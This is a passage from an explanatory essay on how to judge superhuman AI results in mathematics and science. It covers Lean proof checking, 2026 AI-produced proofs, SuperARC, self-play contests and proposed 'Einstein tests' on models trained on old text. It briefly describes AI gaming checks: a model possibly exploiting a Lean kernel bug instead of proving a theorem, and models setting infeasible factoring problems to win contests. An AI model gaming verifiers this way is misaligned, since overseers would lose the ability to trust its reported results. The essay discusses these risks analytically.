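The new construction grows at the same rate as n ln n, so the two limits agree to leading order and no later construction can improve on the factor. For n = 20, the upper limit is 71.96 and the construction gives 65 points, so the true value is from 65 to 71. The benchmark also included a separate challenge to find an example with 66 points for n = 20, one more than the construction gives. A grader who looked only at that challenge would have recorded a failure, even though GPT-5.4 Pro had solved the general problem.

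People prompted the model, and it's unclear how much else they contributed. A success is also less impressive if it took a million attempts instead of one, even though the answer is just as correct. Epoch AI sells access to its verifiers, and in April 2026 OpenAI was the only buyer. A company with a verifier can try as many answers as it can afford before it shows anyone a correct one.

Some tests don't need a pass mark. In an optimization task, the solver tries to make something as large, small or fast as possible, and the examiner only has to measure the result. AlgoTune, for example, measures how much AI systems can speed up numerical programs. Its scores can keep rising well past the best human ones.

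Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues tried this approach in mathematics with AlphaEvolve, an AI system from Google DeepMind. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) gives the results for all 67 problems they had tried by late May 2025. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution in 23 cases, matched it in 36 and fell short in the other eight. Gómez-Serrano noted that an expert in the relevant area might have found any one of the improvements in a few months. No single expert, however, would have produced results across so many areas.

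### What Lean checks

Many important theorems cover infinitely many cases, so there is no single object for a verifier to check. Erdős's unit distance problem is to find the maximum number of pairs of points exactly one unit apart among n points in a plane. Erdős conjectured that for large n this number grows only slightly faster than n. An OpenAI model disproved this in 2026 by showing that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1+δ) such pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

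The exponent is so small that even with 10^100 points, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe, n^0.014 is only about 25. No computer could lay out that many points and count the pairs, and a count for one value of n wouldn't settle the matter anyway. The solution is an argument, so someone or something has to check it.

Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Leo de Moura introduced it at Microsoft in 2013. Its core program, a small one called the kernel, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a professor, a student or an AI model wrote the proof, and no human has to understand it. Most proofs in Lean build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors (Hales 2026, *What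 mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*).

Thomas Hales led one of the largest formal proofs that people wrote by hand. It proved the Kepler conjecture, which is about the densest way to stack spheres. AI has since made such projects far larger and faster.

| Formal proof | Lines of code | Who wrote the code |
|---|---|---|
| Kepler conjecture | About 500,000 | People, in about 20 work-years |
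| Sphere packing in 24 dimensions (March 2026) | About 500,000, later cut to 200,000 | AI (Math Inc.) |
| Fermat's Last Theorem (September 2026) | 13 million | AI (Anthropic), in 11 days |
| Riemann hypothesis (November 2026) | 17 million | AI (Claude, with Alpöge) |

The Kepler team averaged 25,000 lines per work-year. The AI that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem produced almost 1.2 million lines a day, which would have taken the Kepler team about 47 work-years. This comparison overstates the AI's productivity because AI-written proofs contain a lot of padding. People removed 60 percent of the sphere-packing code, and the rest still proved the theorem. Also, only the last row is a new result. The first three concern theorems that humans had already proved on paper, so they are evidence of skill at translation and at filling in details.

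The kernel is software and can have bugs. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a spike in bug reports during 2026, when AI models became very good at finding them. Some people worried that a model told to prove a theorem might find it easier to exploit a bug than to write the proof. Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, has not yet seen a model do this unless asked to. The community still took precautions, and there are now 36 separate checkers for Lean proofs. Breitner wrote one of them, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem, assuming ordinary set theory is consistent.

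### Is it the right theorem?

A computer can confirm that a proof is valid, but people still have to check that it proves the theorem they care about. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives the example of Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. A careless author might write "natural numbers" instead. This version looks right and Lean accepts it as well-formed, but it is false, because Lean counts zero as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

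If a mistake in the formal statement makes a theorem unprovable, no proof will ever compile, and whoever wrote the statement will soon notice. A mistake that makes the theorem easier is worse, because the proof then goes through. The risk is greatest when the statement needs many new definitions. The AI company Axiom has a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The definitions needed to state it take up about 5,600 lines of AI-written code. According to Xena, nobody its writer had met claimed to have checked them all, and the existence of the proof was the best evidence that the statement was right. A proof of this size would probably have failed somewhere if a definition had been wrong.

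OpenAI's release of 722 mathematics papers in October 2026 shows how easily a reader can be misled without any dishonesty. OpenAI published Lean code for 290 of the papers, but in about 38 of these, or 13 percent, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered more, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" may assume that it does. Three of the papers without Lean code have since been retracted over a sign error.

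Xena recommends four tests: the formal statement should match the informal one, the code should compile, the code should prove that exact statement, and the proof should be valid. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis passed all four within a day of its release, according to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The first test was easy because experts had added the formal statement to Mathlib and vetted it before anyone had a proof. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two tools confirmed that the theorem it proved matched Mathlib's statement exactly, and several checkers, including con-leche, accepted the proof. They worked on an inert copy in case the original files contained malicious code.

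The quantum Yang–Mills proof needed much more human judgment. Yang–Mills theories, which date back to 1954 (4 gravitons, *Yang-Mills Exists*, 2026, a physics blog post), describe forces between particles, including the strong force that holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists have used the quantum version for decades without a proof that it is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. In October 2026, OpenAI announced one, and five outside experts agreed to examine it. By early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues were comparing its definitions with the standard ones (*Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*, 2026). Three weeks later, Douglas and colleagues reported that the theorem OpenAI had offered as the test of its claim was at first "a bit too weak" to show that the theory was Yang–Mills. They wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed.

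The proof was therefore stronger than its formal statement had shown. If the committee had accepted the first version, everyone would have reached the correct conclusion about Yang–Mills, but only by luck.

### What AI proved in 2026, and on what groundwork

The Riemann hypothesis is the claim that all the interesting zeros of the zeta function, a function that encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. As Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, this would give the best possible limit on how irregularly the primes are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are about 78,628 primes below one million, which is 130 more than the actual number, 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the error at one million can't exceed about 550, and a similar limit holds for every larger number. Computers had checked enormous ranges without finding an exception, but no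 amount of checking could cover every case.

Levent Alpöge's account credits both him and Claude with a large share of the work. The argument derives from a method that the Russian mathematician Sergei Stepanov developed for a simpler analogue of the problem. Alpöge found a toy setting that combined two ideas and steered the work toward a similar situation in the real problem. From there, Alpöge says, Claude went far beyond him, using areas of number theory in which he is not an expert. The earliest step in the timeline dates from October 6, about six weeks before the announcement. A written version is over 250,000 pages long. Alpöge chose to release only the Lean code, and did so before he had mastered much of the mathematics around the argument.

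Anthropic had previously asked Claude to prove the hypothesis. Claude failed, but it returned a smaller result about the zeta function and recommended that a human number theorist check it, which two of the company's mathematicians did. The later success therefore owed something to the person who steered Claude, though a newer model or more attempts could also account for part of the difference.

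The proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists is half of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. The other half, which concerns the masses of the particles in the theory, remains open. Douglas and colleagues also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work the construction rests on. This makes the AI's contribution hard to measure, because outsiders can't easily tell which steps were new.

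A third result overturned what many experts expected. Multiplying two n-by-n tables of numbers, or matrices, takes about n³ steps by the method taught in school. In 1969, the German mathematician Volker Strassen found a way to save one multiplication in eight at each stage, which lowers the exponent from 3 to log₂ 7, about 2.81. Decades of further work brought it down to about 2.37, and many researchers thought that the true limit was 2. In November 2026, OpenAI released a proof that it is exactly 9/4, as Maier reports in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. For n = 10,000, and ignoring constant factors, that means

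10,000^3 = 10^12 steps by the school method, and
10,000^(9/4) = 10^9 steps at the limit.

The first part of the result is a faster method, which OpenAI had published in October and outside researchers have since proved independently. The second part shows that no method, including undiscovered ones, can do better, which timing programs could never establish. This conclusion also can't have been copied from expert opinion in the training data, because many experts believed the opposite. Nor can the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture, for the same reason.

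OpenAI's September result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, involved the most machine labor. Quanta Magazine reports that 10,000 autonomous AI agents, directed by the company's mathematicians, found a three-dimensional case where the equations "blow up", meaning that a quantity becomes infinite. The result settled another Millennium Prize problem, and Lean has checked it. Hales notes that it allows for forcing, an outside push on the fluid. Williams reports that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution in November.

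The search for elliptic curves of high rank has gone more slowly. An elliptic curve has an equation such as y² = x³ − 2. One rational solution is x = 3, y = 5, because 25 = 27 − 2. From one solution, a simple geometric procedure produces others, such as x = 129/100, y = 383/1000. The rank is the number of independent rational solutions needed to generate all the rest, apart from a finite set. It's easy to confirm that a curve has at least a certain rank when given the curve and the solutions, but it's very hard to find a curve of high rank.

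Between August and November 2026, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank of an elliptic curve from at least 29 to at least 32. Quanta Magazine covered the searches in *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026). No one knows whether ranks have an upper limit. Three steps in four months is fast for such a record, but the searches still relied on a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. The AI systems improved the search without replacing the idea behind it, even though a computer could check every candidate. That counts against the assumption that quick checking is all an AI system needs.

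Lists of successes also leave out the attempts that failed. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* quotes Noam Brown of OpenAI as saying that the company had tried other major problems without success, though it hadn't spent much on each. Solving ten problems out of twelve would suggest that a machine can do almost anything in mathematics, while solving ten out of a thousand would suggest that it is occasionally brilliant or can solve problems of a certain kind. AlphaEvolve's 67 problems are more informative about its success rate than much grander results would be, because Quanta Magazine also reported the failures.

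These results seem clearly superhuman, even allowing for selection. On the most cautious reading, one mathematician working with an AI system did what all previous mathematicians had failed to do in 167 years of work on the Riemann hypothesis. But this was only one field, and Google DeepMind's threshold for superintelligence requires results like this in virtually all fields.

A proof can also be valid without teaching anyone anything. *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition* is by a researcher whose earlier paper was the starting point for another of OpenAI's proofs. It presumes that the quantum parallel repetition proof is correct but calls the AI's account of its reasoning "interesting but opaque", with a leap of intuition at the decisive point. The proof's techniques were probably all known to somebody in neighboring fields. The opacity hardly matters for grading, since checking a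 proof in Lean doesn't require following the intuition behind it. It matters more for whether AI can change a field, because mathematicians build on proofs by understanding them.

### SuperARC

SuperARC (2025), the compression test by Hector Zenil and colleagues, does without human answer keys in a different way. It tests whether a system can find the rule behind some data. The theory comes from algorithmic probability, which measures how likely a random program is to produce a given string of symbols x:

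m(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|), summed over every program p that prints x and then stops.

Here |p| is the length of the program in bits. Short programs contribute most, so a string with a simple rule behind it has a high probability. A theorem by Leonid Levin connects this to K(x), the same shortest-program length that the Legg–Hutter measure uses:

K(x) = −log₂ m(x), give or take a constant.

The theorem suggests a way to estimate K, at least for short strings, by running a huge number of very small programs and counting how often each string comes out. If a string appears once in every 1,024 outputs, its estimated complexity is 10 bits.

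In the test, a system sees a sequence and has to continue it or write a program that generates it. For 1, 4, 9, 16, 25, a program that just prints those five numbers is correct but scores low because it compresses nothing. A program that computes the squares uses the rule behind the sequence. The examiner can keep generating new sequences, which makes contamination unlikely, and can check an answer by running it. In most cases nobody can prove that a program is the shortest possible, so scores aren't limited to what humans can achieve and may have no upper limit.

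Zenil and colleagues also tested their own method, which combines neural networks with the kind of estimate described above. It beat the language models on short binary sequences.

That comparison is less impressive than it sounds, because the winning method approximates the quantity that the test uses as its standard, an advantage no language model had. The theory is also weakest for short strings. As with the Legg–Hutter measure, the result depends on the choice of reference computer, and for a string of a dozen bits, the constant in Levin's theorem can be larger than the string's complexity.

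SuperARC also has a construct validity problem. Compression is plausibly part of scientific discovery, since a law of nature summarizes many observations. But if the same generation of models does poorly at SuperARC and proves major theorems, then either the test misses something important or theorem-proving requires less compression ability than Zenil thought. It would be worth running SuperARC on the models that produced the autumn's proofs.

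### Problems that models set for each other

AI models can also write the exam themselves, so that human ability doesn't limit it. Each model sets problems for the others and gains points by solving problems or by setting ones that its opponents can't solve. The exam gets harder as the models improve, without any work by human experts.

Mathematicians used to compete in this way. In 1535, Antonio Maria Fior and Niccolò Tartaglia set each other 30 problems in Venice. Fior had learned a secret method for solving one type of cubic equation, and all his problems were of that type. Shortly before the deadline, Tartaglia worked out the method independently and then solved all 30 in about two hours.

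Fior's strategy shows the flaw in the basic design, which is that someone who knows a trick can set problems that are very hard for everyone else without being any cleverer than they are. A computer doesn't even need a secret method. It can multiply two 500-digit prime numbers and ask its opponent for the factors. The setter knows the answer and it is easy to check, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find it. Rules against factoring would only push the models toward other problems that are easy to set and hard to solve. A human judge could throw out uninteresting problems, but that would bring back some of the expert labor the scheme was supposed to save.

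The usual way to score such contests is with Elo ratings, which come from chess. If A's rating is R_A and B's is R_B, then A's expected share of the points is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

On the Elo scale, a model rated 400 points above its opponent is expected to score about 91 percent in their matches. There is no maximum rating, so the scale can't saturate the way an exam does. But the ratings are only relative. Even a group of weak models has a top-rated member, and its rating doesn't show whether it could beat a human expert. Testing that would require entering human experts in the contest, and if they lost every round, the ratings would show only that the models were ahead by some large amount.

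Some schemes also have the models grade each other's answers. This is much riskier when there is no verifier or proof checker, because models with similar training are likely to make similar mistakes and would then mark each other's wrong answers as correct.

### Fields where checking takes an experiment

All the strongest results so far come from fields where a computer can check the work. Besides mathematics, these include much of software and parts of cryptography, such as the machine-checked results on lattice systems that Anthropic published in November. Whether the same methods would produce superhuman results in chemistry or medicine is disputed.

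Yudkowsky's argument about the Riemann proof suggests that they would, since an experiment is also a definite test. The way the proofs came about gives this some support. Claude drew on areas that Alpöge hadn't mastered, and the quantum proof used techniques that specialists in other fields probably already knew. A chemist who could do that with the whole scientific literature would have a large advantage before touching any equipment. AlphaFold is an even better example because its subject is the physical world. In the CASP competition, organizers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published. AlphaFold's 2020 predictions were close to the experimental results for most of the proteins.

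Being wrong also has consequences. Suppose a system proposes a million new battery materials, 100 of them work, and a laboratory test gives the wrong result 1 percent of the time.

In the first round, 99 good materials and 9,999 bad ones pass. In the second, 98 good and 100 bad ones pass, and in the third, 97 good and 1 bad one pass.

After one round, only about 1 in 100 of the materials that passed work. Three rounds solve the problem and take about 1.01 million tests in total. These would cost about $10,000 if each test is a one-cent computation, or about a billion dollars if each is a $1,000 experiment. A proof checker costs little to run and almost never passes a bad proof, so a system can find correct proofs even if nearly all its attempts are wrong. AI developers also use automatic checkers in training, where a model may need feedback on millions of attempts. AlphaFold did not need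 new experiments because it learned from more than 100,000 protein structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, and few sciences have a comparable collection of data.

These costs fall if the system makes better guesses. A system that proposed 200 materials, 100 of which worked, would need only a few hundred tests and would be very valuable. The dispute is about whether skill at finding proofs carries over to making good guesses about nature. The mathematical results can't settle it because they include so little information about how many guesses were wrong.

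A laboratory could follow CASP's example by asking an AI system to predict the result of an experiment it already plans to run, then grading the answer when the result comes in. The answers can't have leaked, because nobody has them yet, and the system may do better than any human who made a prediction at the same time. Each question requires only one experiment, however many systems take part. A laboratory could start such a test now, but it wouldn't show whether a system can decide which experiments are worth running.

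## Would rediscovering relativity from older knowledge be proof?

A laboratory that asks an AI system to predict an experiment's result has to wait for that result to check the prediction. Several researchers would avoid the wait by using discoveries that humans have already made. They would train a model only on text from before the discovery, so that it could not have read the answer, then give it the problem and see whether it finds the answer.

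The usual target is one of Albert Einstein's two theories of relativity. Special relativity, from 1905, starts from the idea that everyone measures the same speed of light, however they are moving, and implies that moving clocks run slow. General relativity, from 1915, explains gravity as the curvature of space and time. People who want to test an AI's originality keep choosing these theories because the decisive step in both was an idea rather than a new measurement.

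### The proposals

*"Turing Tests" For An AI Scientist* (Yin, 2024), an early proposal for testing AI through rediscovery, does not include relativity. It lists seven discoveries that a system could make entirely inside a computer. Given the positions of objects in the night sky, an AI would have to work out Kepler's laws and conclude that the planets orbit the Sun (concluding that the Earth does too is an optional bonus). It would also have to find laws of motion by experimenting in the video game Minecraft, the equation of a vibrating string, Maxwell's equations of electromagnetism, an accurate way to solve differential equations numerically, an efficient code for storing text, and a fast sorting method. Yin would treat success on most of the seven as a sign that researchers were on the right track.

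Yin doesn't allow any training on human writing, because traces of a great discovery appear throughout later text. The AI can't be given calculus either, so it has to invent it to describe the string. These rules prevent cheating but also exclude every language model.

In his 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, Hugging Face cofounder Thomas Wolf wanted a test of whether AI can ask new questions. He recalled being a straight-A student and then a mediocre researcher who could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book. He thought AI companies were building the same kind of student, and suggested testing models on a recent discovery they could not have read about. He also predicted that AI would soon produce a proof more elegant than those of the best mathematicians, and said this would not count. He can therefore discount this year's proofs without changing his standard. His claim that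 language models had produced no new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts is harder to defend now.

Benrimoh, Mikus and Rosenfeld made the most detailed proposal in *The Einstein Test* (2025), offering it as a test for potential superintelligence. The computer scientists David Harel and Peter Stone have since joined them, and the group now presents it as a test of whether AI can produce transformative science.

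Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the idea famous. At the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) on February 17, 2026, he proposed training a system only on data from 1911 or earlier and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity. According to the transcript, IISc's *Fireside Chat* (2026), he called this "a true test of whether we have a full AGI system" and said that today's systems could not pass. In an interview covered by heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he said that a general intelligence should not only solve conjectures but also produce groundbreaking ones.

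Rediscovering general relativity would indicate AGI to Hassabis and possible superintelligence to Benrimoh and colleagues. Neither label fits very well. The median human could not have discovered the theory, so rediscovering it would far exceed what Genewein and colleagues require for AGI. But it would fall far short of what they require for ASI, because one physicist discovered it with some help from a mathematician friend.

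### How the Einstein test would work

Benrimoh and colleagues set out six steps:

1. The developers specify their AI and its training procedure. A committee of scientists, historians of science and AI experts checks that nothing in the procedure favors a particular answer.
2. The committee reveals which discovery it has chosen. The developers have not known until now, so they can't have tuned the system for it.
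3. The committee provides a dataset of everything known before the discovery and nothing from afterward. It may add real or simulated sensory data.
4. The developers train the AI on this data while the committee watches for any "guiding hand".
5. The AI receives questions that were unsolved at the time. Historians help to word them as the discoverers would have understood them, and the AI must get no impression that an answer exists.
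6. A separate team answers the AI's requests for experimental results. It supplies them only if scientists of the period could have done the experiment, and it may refuse one that costs far more than the original discovery needed. If the equipment didn't exist, the AI has to invent it.

The run ends when the AI says it has finished, gives up, or reaches a limit on time or computing power. The AI passes if its ideas are formally equivalent to the historical discovery or include it. The committee would not choose lucky finds, such as penicillin, or discoveries that came from exhaustive search.

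Benrimoh and colleagues describe one pass as remarkable and five or ten as extraordinary. The winning systems would then train on everything known today and work on current problems. They would begin with mathematics and physics, where people can verify the answers, and move on to areas such as medicine and politics.

Failing to rediscover relativity would not rule out superintelligence, as Benrimoh and colleagues acknowledge. Humans were just as intelligent when they had very little recorded knowledge, but AI systems benefit greatly from large amounts of good data. A system that failed with only the knowledge recorded by 1905 might still make great discoveries with today's knowledge.

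### When has a system rediscovered relativity?

"Formally equivalent" sounds strict, but it would be hard to apply to special relativity. Nineteenth-century physicists thought that light waves traveled through a substance called the ether. In 1887, Albert Michelson and Edward Morley looked for the effect of the Earth's motion through it and found nothing. As Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* recounts, Hendrik Lorentz kept the ether and proposed that moving objects shrink in their direction of travel, which cancels the expected signal. For a spaceship passing at 60 percent of the speed of light, Lorentz and Einstein would both multiply the length by

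√(1 − 0.6²) = 0.8,

so a 100-meter ship would measure 80 meters. In its final form, Lorentz's theory makes the same measurable predictions as special relativity. Einstein's advance was to drop the ether, along with the belief that time is the same for everyone. An AI that reinvented Lorentz's version would arguably pass, even though it had missed the main idea. It might not even have to reinvent it, because Lorentz published the equations in 1904.

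Benrimoh and colleagues suggest that some tests could instead measure how close a system comes to a physical quantity, such as an orbit. For general relativity, the obvious choice is Mercury. Its orbit slowly rotates, and the rotation is 43 arcseconds per century more than Newton's theory predicts (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). Einstein's theory gives the extra rotation in each orbit as

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)) = 0.1035 arcseconds,

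where G is the gravitational constant, M the Sun's mass, c the speed of light, a half the length of the orbit's long axis, and e a measure of how stretched the orbit is. Mercury completes about 415 orbits per century, and 415 × 0.1035 = 43.

Getting the right number would not prove much either. Paul Gerber, a German schoolteacher, published the same formula in 1898, deriving it from a theory of gravity that physicists later rejected. A system with a 1911 cutoff could find it in the published literature. The examiners would therefore have to judge the system's reasoning too, so the result would again depend on human opinion, which a clear pass mark was supposed to avoid.

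### Three models that learned from old text

Nobody has run the full Einstein test, but several groups have trained language models on historical text. The table lists three of them. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are words or pieces of words.

| Model | Text ends | Parameters | Training text | Relativity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.29 billion | 22 billion tokens | Tried, mostly failed |
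| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | No reported attempt |
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | Too late for either theory |

Michael Hla, an independent researcher, tried to get quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity out of a model trained on nineteenth-century text, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper feature on these experiments. He described phenomena to the model such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once answered that light breaks up into separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta. It usually failed, producing plausible period prose without any grasp of how the phenomena were related.

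Even the one good answer is hard to interpret. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla used rewards for better answers to train an earlier version to explain why its old physics fails to account for the photoelectric effect and two other phenomena. That training revealed that the old physics was wrong, and where. Another card, *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)*, shows that the training data behind the physics models included physics texts up to 1905. By then Max Planck had proposed that energy comes in separate packets. The standard base model's training data also included some text from after 1900, according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, the card for a cleaner version.

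*Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports a test of a different kind of discovery. Models trained only on pre-1931 text were given a few examples of Python, a programming language from the 1990s, and asked to write new programs. The correct programs were all single simple lines or small changes to an example. In the best case, talkie was given a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter forward five places, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. The success is modest, but the model could not have memorized the answer.

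### Leaks from the future

Later text can get into these models through ordinary library records. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, found that these records may date a journal by the year it began, so a volume from the 1960s can end up in a collection meant to stop at 1913. They traced TypewriterLM's information about the US Civil Rights Act of 1964 to such a volume. An earlier version of talkie could describe Franklin Roosevelt's presidency, and the current one contains information about the United Nations.

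Training a model to hold a conversation can also introduce modern influence. Levine and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude to grade talkie's answers, and they accept that this inevitably made its behavior more modern. Luo and colleagues were stricter, limiting every answer they trained TypewriterLM on to words from an old source passage and a short list of words such as "the" and "this".

Both teams measured leakage using their models' surprise at descriptions of historical events, defined as the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability a model gives a text, divided by the text's length in bytes. For example, a model that gives a 100-byte sentence a probability of 2^(−120) has a surprise of 1.2 bits per byte. Talkie's surprise rose for events after 1930 and was especially high for those of the 1950s and 1960s. For a modern model that Luo and colleagues tested, surprise stayed roughly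 flat across the centuries, as expected if it was trained on text about all of them.

A few leaks can easily go unnoticed in an average like this, so Luo and colleagues also asked the models directly about 1,744 events. The table shows how often the models gave correct information, even if they got the year wrong.

| Model | Events before cutoff | Events after cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| talkie | 53.3% | 0.9% |
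| TypewriterLM | 20.3% | 0.6% |
| GPT-1900 | 13.5% | 0.2% |

The figures for later events look tiny, but these models also forget most of what they were meant to learn. If TypewriterLM recalls 20.3 percent of the events it has read about, then recalling 0.6 percent of later events suggests that it had read about roughly

0.6 / 20.3 = 3 percent of them.

The same calculation gives 1.7 percent for talkie and 1.5 percent for GPT-1900. These are crude estimates. A leaked event probably appears in only a few places, which would make the true share higher than estimated, while a lucky guess that the grader accepted would make it lower.

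In the Einstein test, one sentence about starlight bending near the Sun could be a decisive hint if it leaked into the training data. Such leaks would probably be a bigger problem with better models, which retain more of their training data and can infer more from a small clue.

### Too little old text

None of these models is strong enough for its failure to mean much. On the harder part of a grade-school science test, where guessing would get about 25 percent, TypewriterLM scored 27.9 percent and talkie 35.6 percent. Some of the questions use modern language unfamiliar to the models, but a model at that level had no realistic chance of discovering general relativity.

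The main reason is a shortage of text. Meta trained a Llama 3 model of about TypewriterLM's size on some 15 trillion tokens, roughly 280 times as much as the 1913 collection contains. Old text is also full of scanning errors. Levine and colleagues found that a model learned only 30 percent as efficiently from conventional machine transcriptions as from human ones, though simple cleaning raised this to 70 percent. They estimate they could collect well over a trillion tokens, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Such a model would also need to read German, the language in which Einstein and Planck published, but the collections behind talkie and TypewriterLM are almost entirely in English.

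Benrimoh and colleagues reasonably reply that people become intelligent on much less text. Someone who read 300 words a minute for four hours every day from the age of 11 to 36, Einstein's age when he completed general relativity, would read about 660 million words. TypewriterLM's collection has around 40 billion, or 60 times as many. A system that learned as efficiently as a person could therefore take the test with the existing text.

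That makes it a test of efficient learning as well as originality, and a system could be very original without being an efficient learner. It also rules out testing the models that produced this year's proofs, because they were all trained on Einstein's work. *AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, tries to get around this by removing the technical vocabulary from known discoveries and presenting them to ordinary models as puzzles. Researchers can then test strong models, but a strong model may still recognize relativity without the usual vocabulary.

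### Hints and lucky hits

A question can give away the answer even if the training text contains nothing about relativity. Benrimoh and colleagues warn about this at length, but then suggest asking the AI to explain "time dilation", the slowing of moving clocks. Time dilation was one of the strangest consequences of Einstein's theory, and nobody had observed it by 1905, so a question that mentions it gives away much of the solution.

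The question itself is a subtler hint. Wolf complained that AI systems don't ask the questions everyone else has missed, but the fifth step of the Einstein test supplies the question. A pass would show that a system could answer one of the great questions of physics, but not whether it would have thought to ask it.

Luck is easier to deal with. Suppose a weak model has a 1 percent chance of producing a sentence that a generous judge would accept as the right idea. If its developer runs it 100 times, the chance of at least one such sentence is

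1 − 0.99^100 = 63 percent.

Judges who already know the discovery are likely to grade generously, because a phrase like "separate pulses" stands out only to someone who has heard of light quanta. The developer should fix the number of attempts in advance and publish every answer. With ten different discoveries and one attempt at each, the same model would have about a 1 in 40 million chance of five or more successes. Five successes would therefore rule out luck, but later knowledge could still have leaked into the training data.

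### Can a language model make the leap?

Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks more text and better questions would not be enough. *LLMs can't jump* (Zahavy, 2026) divides reasoning into induction, which finds a general rule in many examples; deduction, which works out what follows from a rule; and abduction, which invents an explanation for something puzzling. Zahavy argues that language models are good at induction and improving quickly at deduction, but that general relativity required abduction.

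Induction would not have been enough because there was hardly any error in Newton's theory to learn from. Experiments had confirmed to about one part in a billion that an object's resistance to being pushed matches the pull of gravity on it, as the theory assumed. Mercury's orbit was the one known anomaly, and astronomers blamed it on an undiscovered planet. Deduction would not have been enough either, because the necessary premises were missing. Einstein found a crucial one by imagining a person falling from a roof, who would feel no gravity, and later an observer in an accelerating elevator, who could not tell acceleration from gravity. Zahavy thinks imagining such situations takes a physical sense of the world, which models that learn from text don't have, and that AI systems will need realistic simulations in which they can act.

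Zahavy concedes, however, that a modern language model given the assumptions Einstein had by 1915 could plausibly derive general relativity. It might even avoid the mistake that set Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann back two years, when they came very close to the right equations in 1913 and rejected them.

That concession creates a problem for Hassabis's version of the test. Einstein had the thought about the falling person in 1907 and published the resulting principle well before the end of 1911. A complete library from 1911 would contain it, and a model could start from there. Other important steps, such as the use of curved geometry, came in 1912 and 1913, so a 1911 cutoff still leaves plenty to discover. But testing the most famous leap would require a cutoff before 1907. Hla's experiment has a more extreme version of the same problem, because Hla gave the model the elevator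 thought experiment. The model failed even with that help, so its failure can't be evidence that language models lack the ability to make the leap themselves.

Better evidence for Zahavy's view comes from an experiment by Sendhil Mullainathan of MIT and colleagues. They trained a model on simulated planets that obeyed Newton's laws, to see whether it would discover the law of gravity. 张 reports that it produced a different, incorrect law for each planetary system. The model had learned something about orbits, but not the simple rule behind them. It was a specialized model, though, so the result doesn't show that a general one with mathematical tools would fail in the same way.

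In *The Creative Mind* (1990), the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden described three kinds of creativity, which allow a less absolute view of the question. Combinational creativity puts familiar ideas together in unfamiliar ways. Exploratory creativity finds new possibilities within accepted rules, as when a chess player discovers a new opening. Transformational creativity changes the rules, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. Special relativity was transformational because it abandoned universal time. In Boden's terms, Zahavy is saying that language models are capable of the first two kinds of creativity but not the third.

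Boden's account makes transformation less mysterious, because one way to transform a set of rules is to drop one of them. A program could list the assumptions of 1905 physics, remove them one at a time, and see which contradictions disappear. Universal time would be on any thorough list, since the French mathematician Henri Poincaré had questioned it in 1898. Recognizing which of the resulting theories deserves years of work is harder, and Boden thought that judging new ideas was a major difficulty for computers. But a system can be better or worse at judging ideas, so this difficulty doesn't support Zahavy's conclusion that language models are "structurally incapable" of the leap.

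A mathematical result from this year weakens that conclusion a little more. Mullainathan regards AI's disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture as a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions. But he adds that it still combined ideas from the existing literature, unlike Einstein. That sounds like combination and exploration with a little transformation. Zahavy wrote in January and limited the proposal to the physical sciences, so the disproof is not a direct counterexample. But if AI can introduce small abstractions, anyone who says it cannot introduce large ones should explain where the limit is.

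Boden also distinguished between ideas that are new to the person who has them and ideas that are new in history. This distinction is probably the best defense of the Einstein test. If a model derived relativity without any leaks or hints, Einstein's earlier publication wouldn't change what the model had to do, so it wouldn't make the achievement any smaller.

### The Penadés case

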